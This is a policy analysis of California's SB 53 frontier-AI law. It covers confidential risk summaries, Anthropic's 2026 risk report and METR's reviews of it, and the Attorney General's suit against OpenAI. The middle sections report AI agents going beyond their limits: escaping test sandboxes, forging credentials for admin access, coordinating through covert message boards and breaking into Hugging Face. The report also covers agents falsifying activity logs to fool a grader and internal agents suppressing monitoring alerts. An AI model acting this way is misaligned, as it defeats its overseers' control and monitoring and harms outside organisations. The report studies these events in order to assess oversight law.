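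A state official who read a summary of that assessment would have seen the correct conclusion but probably none of the problems. The duty to follow a framework may therefore stop a company from skipping assessment entirely, but it does little to prevent weak assessments unless the company has promised specific methods. The ban on misleading statements covers the summaries, but a company that sincerely and reasonably relied on a poor survey would not violate it.

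### How the assessments became confidential

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made risk assessments of internally used models public. To address opponents' concerns, legislators removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and had companies send confidential summaries to Cal OES instead. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists this among the ways legislators had narrowed the bill since the committee last voted on it. The analysis covers the bill as amended six days before the hearing.

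Other changes on the same list made this one more important. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, so no auditor would check the information withheld from the public. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. The text was published late in the week before the hearing, and according to the analysis, some advocates may not have had time to update their positions.

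The bill also exempted the summaries from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain one through a records request.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. An honest assessment of an unreleased model might describe gaps in the company's monitoring, which would help an attacker, or training results that a competitor would want. Companies may also write more frankly for a small group of officials than for the public. Arnold and Llerena, who want much more reporting, also want clear confidentiality rules. But the legislature could have kept a short public version alongside the confidential one, as it did, in effect, for released models.

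New York adopted almost the same arrangement, and Morrison Foerster mentions no required contents for the summaries to DIGIT. The main differences are that DIGIT has a say over the schedule and can add reporting requirements by rule. For example, it could require each summary to list the models in use, the date when staff gained access and the tests the company ran. SB 53 lets Cal OES make regulations only to recognize federal reporting rules, so California would probably need a new law to require similar details.

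### What Anthropic published in August 2026

Because the summaries are confidential, Anthropic's public risk reports are the closest available example of what one might contain. Anthropic publishes these reports separately from its filings, under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and they cover released models as well as internal ones. The summaries it sends to Cal OES could be a page long or could use the same text as the reports.

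The August report runs to 186 pages, and SiliconANGLE says such reports usually come out every three to six months. The longest part visible in the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concerns misalignment. Anthropic argues there that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low, and that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all its behavior without the company knowing. It then argues that its precautions would probably limit the harm if some of this were wrong. It also argues that misalignment is more likely to lead to catastrophe through Anthropic's own use of the models than through customers' use.

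An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors internal use. Automated systems check models' activity after the fact, while sandboxes (closed computing environments), code reviews and blocking classifiers are meant to stop harmful actions before they take effect. The report also covers the review before internal deployment, the limitations of the report's argument and Claude's assessment of that argument. An official who received this much detail every three months would know a good deal about how the company runs its models.

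Anthropic also included unflattering material. Axios reported that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months in 133 million exchanges with contractors. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) treats that disclosure as the main news of the report. An internal-use summary might not have to cover that lapse, because neither state defines internal use and a company could argue that contractors' conversations with a model don't count.

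In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, who had at first been skeptical of these reports, welcomed the amount of new information that Anthropic had no obligation to disclose. His approval was conditional on the company not "silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the public version could not check. That version was redacted and described the models as of 15 July. It was published 30 days later, but would not cover a model that staff had started using at the end of July.

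### What METR learned from the private version

METR staff had access to more information and published two reviews of parts of the August report, on quite different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions.

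The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on 5 November. The evaluators had the private report and extensive other internal data. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

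The disagreement is about how Anthropic described one number. In its public report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

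The public report mildly understated the acceleration. Its sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate and was not plainly false, but it omitted how close that estimate was to a factor of two and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. A reader could easily have thought that the company was well short of doubling its pace.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The same day, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 27 weeks of work for one person. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

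Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staffing data, surveys, and forecasts of a future model's results. METR also learned when each model had become available to most employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

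Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and a grader can check the result. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that restriction. How far the gains extend to open-ended work is uncertain.

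The estimate is also uncertain. METR said it would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The results below come from its main measurement, which used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks.

| Analysis | Rate of improvement since October 2025, compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
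| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

These figures are all above one, so the evidence for some acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a doubling. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Staff polled on Slack said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. An employee who sets up experiments in an hour rather than a day may still have to wait for a training run.

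METR's estimate and Anthropic's August sentence also describe slightly different things. METR counted acceleration from every cause as of October, while Anthropic described only AI's effect on its research that summer. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. So the October estimate doesn't prove the August sentence wrong. The private report is better evidence that the public wording was too reassuring.

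The study's use of unreleased models may be its most useful feature for state officials. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but that this explanation fails once the internal models are included. His own figures suggest a smaller difference, since the estimate rises only from about 1.7 to 1.9. But METR also found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

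Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and describe where redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

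### What this suggests about the state summaries

If Anthropic could understate an important number in a 186-page public report, a company could also do so in a short summary for Cal OES. This is an inference about what the law allows, not evidence that Anthropic or anyone else has misled California. The confidential filing might even be more candid than the public report, as Anthropic's private report was. But a summary has to leave things out, and it could easily omit a qualification such as "it seems plausible we do exceed" two. METR noticed the difference because it had the private report and weeks of access to the data behind it, and SB 53 doesn't entitle Cal OES to either.

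A company might have grounds to leave the pace of its research out of the summary. The clause covers only catastrophic risk, and faster research is not itself an incident that kills people or destroys property, although it could bring dangerous capabilities sooner. An official might therefore receive every summary without learning that a company had doubled its pace of research.

If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress on well-specified tasks in three months as it used to make in six, so a quarterly summary can miss more than before.

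Outside researchers can sometimes test a company's claims about internal use directly. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which people spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, but they depended on the company's cooperation. A Cal OES official can compare Anthropic's confidential summary with a long public report and METR's criticisms of it, but may have only the summary for a company that publishes nothing similar.

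## The Hugging Face intrusion and the definition of a reportable incident

Cal OES can also learn about an unreleased model from an incident report, but a company must file one only for a "critical safety incident." The first public test of that definition came in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI and outside investigators later published long reports on the intrusion. Cal OES holds that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion to the state.

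### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The other was an unreleased research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a small number of employees used the research model, and OpenAI says it never intended to release it. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It ran the agents in separate closed environments with no direct internet access.

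Many of the tasks were impossible because of flaws in the test, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet through an internal OpenAI service, and went on to Hugging Face in search of information about the test. The fullest account of their behavior is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by staff of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. It reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The unreleased model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

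OpenAI says the agents ran code in 41 places in Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data and no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face customers' data.

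OpenAI had several warnings before this. In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for each other, and late that month an internal team saw some of these messages, along with internet access that OpenAI hadn't allowed. On 26 June, agents taking the same hacking test gained administrator control of an internal service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it didn't need to be stopped. The service went down on 4 July, and on 5 July responders discovered the break-in and took the service offline. OpenAI added restrictions and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

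The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff back to the hacking test. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, and OpenAI announced its role the next day.

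If the intrusion was a critical safety incident and OpenAI "discovered" it on 20 July, the company had to report it to Cal OES by 4 August. By then, the basic facts had been public for two weeks.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The table compares the July events with the statutory text, as reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA archive of AI laws.

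| Kind of incident | Did the July events qualify? |
| --- | --- |
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury | No; there were no known injuries |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | No; there were no known injuries, and no known loss anywhere near $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | No; there were no known injuries, whether or not OpenAI lost control |
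| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The intrusion falls outside the second kind of reportable incident only because it did not cause enough harm. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three types of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk.

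The third kind has a much lower threshold, because one bodily injury is enough. If the agents had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had been hurt as a result, OpenAI would probably have had to report it. This isn't certain, because SB 53 doesn't define loss of control. When legislators raised the subject in August, OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, said the term had technical and legal meanings and declined to classify the event until the company had finished its investigation.

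That leaves deception, the only kind of incident that requires no actual harm. Arnold and Llerena examined the conditions for deception in July and concluded that it was unclear whether the law covered the intrusion. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the same question arises there.

### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents may just have used every available means to complete their tasks, which would be disobedient but not necessarily deceptive.

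The METR and Redwood investigators reported on 26 August that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 activity logs they examined, or about 7%, contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified to misrepresent what they had done. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their logs, and those that worked out how to do it shared the method with the rest.

However, whenever the investigators found an agent reasoning about falsification, it was trying to fool an automated scorer and not a human. The agents believed this scorer would read their logs and fail them if it saw that they had cheated, but OpenAI's version of the test had no scorer that read the logs. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title as the full report, adds that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". One of the most severe examples of deceiving humans was a misleading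 description, aimed at Hugging Face and not at OpenAI, that was attached to a malicious change in Hugging Face's code. The falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious trials of the method.

Fooling a machine may count as deceiving its owner. SB 53 refers to deceptive techniques "against the frontier developer", and a developer is usually a company. An employee who falsifies receipts to get them past accounting software has deceived the employer, even if no person ever looks at them. OpenAI's researchers also rely on these logs to find out what an agent did, so a false entry could mislead them even if the agent did not intend to.

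OpenAI could reasonably reply that a scorer grades a test, which is arguably different from the "controls or monitoring" that the law protects. It could also reply that a trial that changes one harmless line of a log hardly subverts anything.

The break-in of 26 June may be better evidence of deception, although it has received less attention as such. OpenAI reports that agents used a forged credential to obtain administrator rights over its internal service. The agents clearly defeated a control, and did so by passing off something false as genuine. A court might still see this as ordinary hacking. If every forged credential counted as deception, a large share of escapes from a test environment would meet this condition.

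The log finding strengthens the case for coverage because it shows concealment that Arnold and Llerena could only guess at. But the deception was aimed at an automated grader and was mostly practice, so it is still arguable whether the condition is met.

### Whether the test exclusion applies

The law excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a KQED article from the week of OpenAI's announcement, interprets this exclusion broadly, saying the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running".

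Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the text better because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that the purpose was to measure the models' cyber capabilities, and each agent's instructions were to attack one assigned program through one specified weakness. Nothing in that design called for the agents to falsify their logs or attack OpenAI's own systems.

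KQED's article happens to contain a much better example of what the exclusion seems to cover. In an April test, a researcher dared an early Mythos model, built by Anthropic, to escape from a sealed-off computer system and report back. The model did so. If it had deceived Anthropic's controls along the way, that would have been more or less what the researcher had asked to see. (It then went further than the challenge required, and the exclusion might not cover that part.)

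Under the broad reading, any evaluation would excuse any deception, so the law would also not cover many of the cases in which a new model first evades its developer's controls. The exception is more likely meant to spare companies from filing a report each time a deception test produces deception.

The agents often recognized in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and one declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. This counts against one response OpenAI could make, which is that it asked for aggressive hacking and got it, so only the degree was unwanted. That response might still persuade someone who takes "this behavior" to mean attacking computer systems generally.

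### Whether the events demonstrated increased catastrophic risk

Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was the hardest to meet. Stronger hacking ability makes a model more dangerous, but so do most other improvements in capability. The intrusion injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 doesn't specify a baseline for the increase or who should judge it. OpenAI might compare the model with its predecessor, or compare what it believed about the model on 7 July with what it knew on 21 July. The second comparison makes a much stronger case for reporting. OpenAI called the event unprecedented and wrote that it "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". Lindsay told legislators that it was a real example of AI carrying out an entire attack without human direction. One of the METR and Redwood investigators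 called the attack a "major warning shot" in a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

All of this evidence concerns the attack, but the statute requires the model to deceive its developer "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk. On a strict reading, only the falsified logs and forged credentials count as evidence of that risk, and a few practice entries in a log don't show much. On a looser reading, the whole episode counts, including hundreds of agents working together for days to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

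The best argument for a report is that a model able to both hack into another company and falsify the record of what it did is more dangerous than one that can only hack. Companies depend on monitoring to stop a dangerous model before it does serious damage, and if the record is false, the developer may notice too late.

So the log finding slightly supports the claim that even the hardest condition was met, and a cautious company could reasonably have filed a report. But California would have had trouble penalizing OpenAI for not filing one, because each condition is open to dispute and all of them must be met.

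The finding also complicates the deadline. If the falsified logs made a previously unreportable event reportable, and OpenAI first learned of them from the investigation published on 26 August, the 15 days would have ended on 10 September. But OpenAI must have known earlier, because it gave the investigators feedback before publication. SB 53 lets a developer amend a report after learning more, but it does not expressly require a developer to reconsider an earlier decision not to file.

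Arnold and Llerena object to this whole arrangement. A state needs a report to find out whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous, but under the fourth kind of incident, the company has to decide both questions before it owes the report.

### The hearing of 10 August

The California Assembly's cybersecurity and privacy committees held a joint hearing twenty days after OpenAI's announcement. Jonathan Snow, head of Cal OES's homeland security division, told them that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. He gave little reasoning for that statement, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

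Snow introduced it as something that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, had already said. Bauer-Kahan then listed the thresholds as she understood them: computing power, money, death or injury to 50 people, and $1 billion in damage. Snow didn't correct the list or mention deception. The hearing's background paper had also left out the fourth kind of incident, describing the law as requiring reports of death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. As a result, Cal OES publicly concluded that the law didn't apply, but it didn't discuss the only part of the definition that might have applied. Its staff may have analyzed the question privately, but the falsified logs became public only 16 days later.

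Bauer-Kahan also asked whether the state's portal had received any reports. Snow didn't answer yes or no, but said Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents and on sharing information. He had acknowledged earlier that officials knew of the incidents through voluntary public disclosure, not a legal duty to report. He also said the state's cybersecurity center had briefed AI developers on their SB 53 duties after the incidents. The law had been in force for seven months, and Snow said the center was still writing procedures for responding to reports.

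Bauer-Kahan's comments on compliance need some care. In his article for Mission Local, Pho reported that, according to Bauer-Kahan, no frontier company met the thresholds for having to report an incident when the bill passed. The transcript has her saying that "no company had met the thresholds in the legislation", with no mention of incident reports. Since she later included computing power and money among the thresholds, she may have meant that the law didn't yet apply to any company. (The transcript contains obvious errors, including answers attributed to the wrong witnesses, so its exact wording isn't fully reliable either.)

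Both sources include her next remark, that it was unclear to date whether anyone was actually complying with SB 53. She was one legislator expressing doubt, and she gave no example of a violation. OpenAI and Anthropic had by then published frameworks meant to satisfy the law, so they were at least acting as though it covered them. Cal OES did not tell her whether they had also made all the confidential filings they owed, though it could have.

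She ended up suggesting that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful to the state than what it would get under SB 53.

### What a report would have told the state

An incident report has four required parts, and OpenAI could have completed all of them in a few lines:

- **Date:** 8 to 13 July 2026.
- **Why it qualifies:** A model used deception to get around our controls, in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk.
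- **What happened:** During an internal test, AI agents reached the internet and entered another company's systems. We have stopped the test.
- **Internal use involved:** Yes.

Even the last answer is debatable, since a company might argue that testing a model is different from using it. This hypothetical report would apparently be complete without naming Hugging Face, identifying the model or mentioning the warnings in May and June, although a company could volunteer much more.

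Arnold and Llerena write that officials would also want to know how difficult the test environment was to escape, what the company had told the agents to do, how long it took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before. Officials would also want to know when the company would start using the model again, and with what protections.

OpenAI answered many of these questions voluntarily. In its technical report, it dated the earlier break-ins and admitted that staff let the June test continue. The report also shows that eleven days passed between 8 July, when the agents reached the internet, and the alert that led to their discovery. OpenAI described how it shut down the research model, stopped training it and removed the internal service that the agents had exploited. It conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

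OpenAI had first said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. The outside investigators added evidence about the agents' reasoning and found that learning how the scorer worked seemed to be the more important motive, which made the question of deception much more pressing. They also found that agents sometimes sacrificed their own chances of passing the test to gather information for the others.

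This investigation had much better access than SB 53 gives Cal OES. Over three visits, the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and questioned nine of its researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, because there was far too much material for people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. The investigators caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not run the research model themselves, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

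OpenAI also set limits on the subject. The investigators agreed not to examine:

- how effective OpenAI's safeguards were;
- how far the security breach extended;
- how well OpenAI investigated the incident and planned to prevent another;
- whether the behavior belonged to a broader pattern, or how it had arisen in training.

Their report covered only 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model.

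A state official would probably care most about the excluded matters. The agents' reasoning helps explain the models, but judging the company requires examining its decision to keep the test running on 27 June. The only public account of that decision is OpenAI's own, which the investigators did not check. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the investigators' report did a good job but covered little about OpenAI's organizational failures, and that it remained an open question what the company knew and when. According to Mission Local, Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the intrusion. It may provide some answers that a four-part incident report would not have provided.

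### How the definition came to require actual harm

The legislature narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident before it passed SB 53, as another concession to the bill's opponents. It limited "certain categories" of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*.

The analysis doesn't name the categories, but they are presumably access to model weights and loss of control, since the final text requires death or bodily injury for both. Without that requirement, OpenAI would have had to make the difficult argument that agents which left their test environment and attacked another company for three days were still under its control.

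Under the same condition, if a foreign government copied the weights of a company's most dangerous model, the company would not have to report the theft as the first kind of incident until somebody was injured. The state would then learn of the theft too late to help prevent the harm. Arnold and Llerena argue that model theft and loss of control should be reportable even if no harm has followed.

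A Cal OES spokesperson defended the law's limits, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable in general, because an office that received a report of every phishing email, stolen laptop and ordinary break-in at an AI company would struggle to find the important ones. But the Hugging Face intrusion was unusual because a company's own models carried out the attack. A law could require companies to report attacks by their own models without also covering routine security incidents.

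Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed the earlier bill would have covered the intrusion, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The article doesn't explain which pathways he meant, so his claim is hard to assess as a point about incident reporting. SB 1047 would have done more in other ways, by requiring yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. An auditor might have noticed the May message boards, but only if the audit came at the right time and looked at training runs.

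Wiener has an interest in vindicating his first bill, and he was running for Congress at the time. He had been more positive about the second bill in July, when he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong and that he and the governor had worked hard to produce something meaningful. The two views are compatible because a useful law can still miss a serious event. Newsom's office responded that SB 53 was designed to be updated, and the state has since begun to consider wider reporting.

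### Other incidents in 2026

The intrusion was one of several containment failures that became public in 2026. In the table, "none" means that no report to Cal OES is on the public record. A confidential report could still exist, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests.

| Event | How it became known | State report on record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May | Reuters reported it several months later | None |
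| An unreleased OpenAI model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code | OpenAI disclosed it on 20 July | None |
| Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organizations during tests | Anthropic searched its old test logs and disclosed the cases on 30 July | None |
| Meta's AI gained unauthorized access to an outside business's systems | Meta disclosed it voluntarily | None |
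| An OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, and the company paused work on its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI described it publicly | None |

Mission Local's article cites the Reuters report on the German website and says SB 53 didn't cover that incident or the Anthropic and Meta cases. Snow also described both companies' disclosures as voluntary.

The Anthropic cases would be harder to fit into the fourth kind of incident than OpenAI's. Kyla Guru, the company's witness at the August hearing, said that an outside firm running the tests had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, and the real organizations had names very similar to those of the fictional targets. Guru said at one point that the models believed they were still in the exercise and at another that Claude had realized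 it was online, so what they understood is not entirely clear. Neither account suggests that Claude deceived Anthropic. One of the models wasn't a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages companies to report incidents with non-frontier models but doesn't require it.

Anthropic found these cases because OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. After reading about it, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs for anything similar. A confidential report from OpenAI to Cal OES would probably not have prompted this search, since SB 53 allows the state to share incident reports with other parts of government but has no provision for warning other developers.

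The September pause shows that an event a company treats as serious may fall outside the legal definition. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) explains that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The company now runs its frontier training without a live internet connection and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. But internet access is not in itself a critical safety incident. OpenAI could halt this work for a week and a half without having to report it to California, unless the model had injured someone, caused catastrophic harm, or deceived the company in a way that met every condition of the fourth kind of critical safety incident.

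## California's lawsuit against OpenAI, and what investigators and employees can tell the state

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion in early September 2026, about six weeks after the company admitted its role. He did not need an incident report to start investigating. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting, quotes him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

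### What the lawsuit alleges

Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI Group PBC, the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew was flawed, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and meanwhile told the public that its tests were secure and closely watched.

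His first legal claim is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, because its conduct was dangerous and its safety promises were deceptive. His second is that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a large number of people share. He argues that anyone with an internet-connected computer now bears some of the risk and cost of OpenAI's experiments.

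Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the practices and remove the nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he also wants the company to repay improperly obtained money and give up profits from the practices. The civil penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so they would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both defendants. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted each customer who received a misleading statement. The orders probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, because a judge could change how it runs its tests.

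OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed unauthorized access by their own models this year, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its precautions. OpenAI also pointed to its published technical report and to the independent report by METR and Redwood staff. The independent report did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, so it does little to rebut Bonta's main allegations.

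### Whether the case relies on SB 53

The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, where the Unfair Competition Law begins, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisances. SB 53 doesn't appear in the caption or the complaint's introduction, in the summary of the suit in the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), or in the news reports by Boone, Xinhua and Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

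SB 53 could still come into the case indirectly. A plaintiff can prove an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law by showing that the defendant broke another statute, such as SB 53. Bonta could therefore allege an SB 53 violation without seeking that statute's own penalty. He might also add a separate claim later if he found evidence that OpenAI had broken its safety framework.

Some of his allegations closely resemble SB 53 violations. He alleges that OpenAI didn't follow its own internal policies and made misleading statements about safety, and SB 53 prohibits versions of both. But SB 53 binds a company to its framework, not to its other policies, and OpenAI's framework is vague. The good-faith exception might also excuse some of the statements.

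Under the older laws, Bonta doesn't have to show a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, or dispute Cal OES's view that the intrusion was not reportable. Those laws also let him ask for court orders, while SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines. These advantages would be reason enough to choose the older laws, though he may have had other reasons.

### What the public did not already know

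The complaint's most important new allegation is that OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had left more than 50 of them undisclosed.

The figure of 80 incidents needs some caution because Bonta does not define loss of control in the complaint's introduction. The incidents could range from an agent opening a forbidden web page to another attack on an outside company. In August, OpenAI's witness before the legislature would not say whether even the Hugging Face intrusion was a loss of control, so the phrase may be Bonta's and not the company's. But OpenAI neither disputes nor explains the number in the replies that Boone and Smalley quote.

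OpenAI could have lost control 80 times, a number Bonta learned by asking, without having to report any of those incidents to Cal OES as a loss of control, since nobody is known to have been hurt.

Most of the other facts in the complaint's introduction came from public sources. Bonta describes attacks on databases of widely used code, informational websites, and foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, and he credits OpenAI and third parties with identifying them. OpenAI had also voluntarily disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behavior, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

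Boone reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These agents were apparently doing ordinary internal work. If so, the exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception, which complicates the Hugging Face case, would not apply. The event might then have been a critical safety incident of the fourth kind if the agents used deception and the event demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk, though neither is clear from Boone's description.

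### What the Attorney General can demand

California law lets the Attorney General subpoena documents and testimony during an investigation and ask a judge to enforce the subpoena if the company resists. He can therefore demand the emails behind an incident report or question the engineer who wrote it, which Cal OES cannot do under SB 53. Now that he has sued, he can also use the tools of civil litigation, including written questions that OpenAI must answer under oath and depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial.

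In the Hugging Face case, the obvious decision to investigate is the one on 27 June to let the hacking test continue after an alert. A state lawyer could ask who advised continuing, what they had seen, whether anyone objected and whether senior managers knew.

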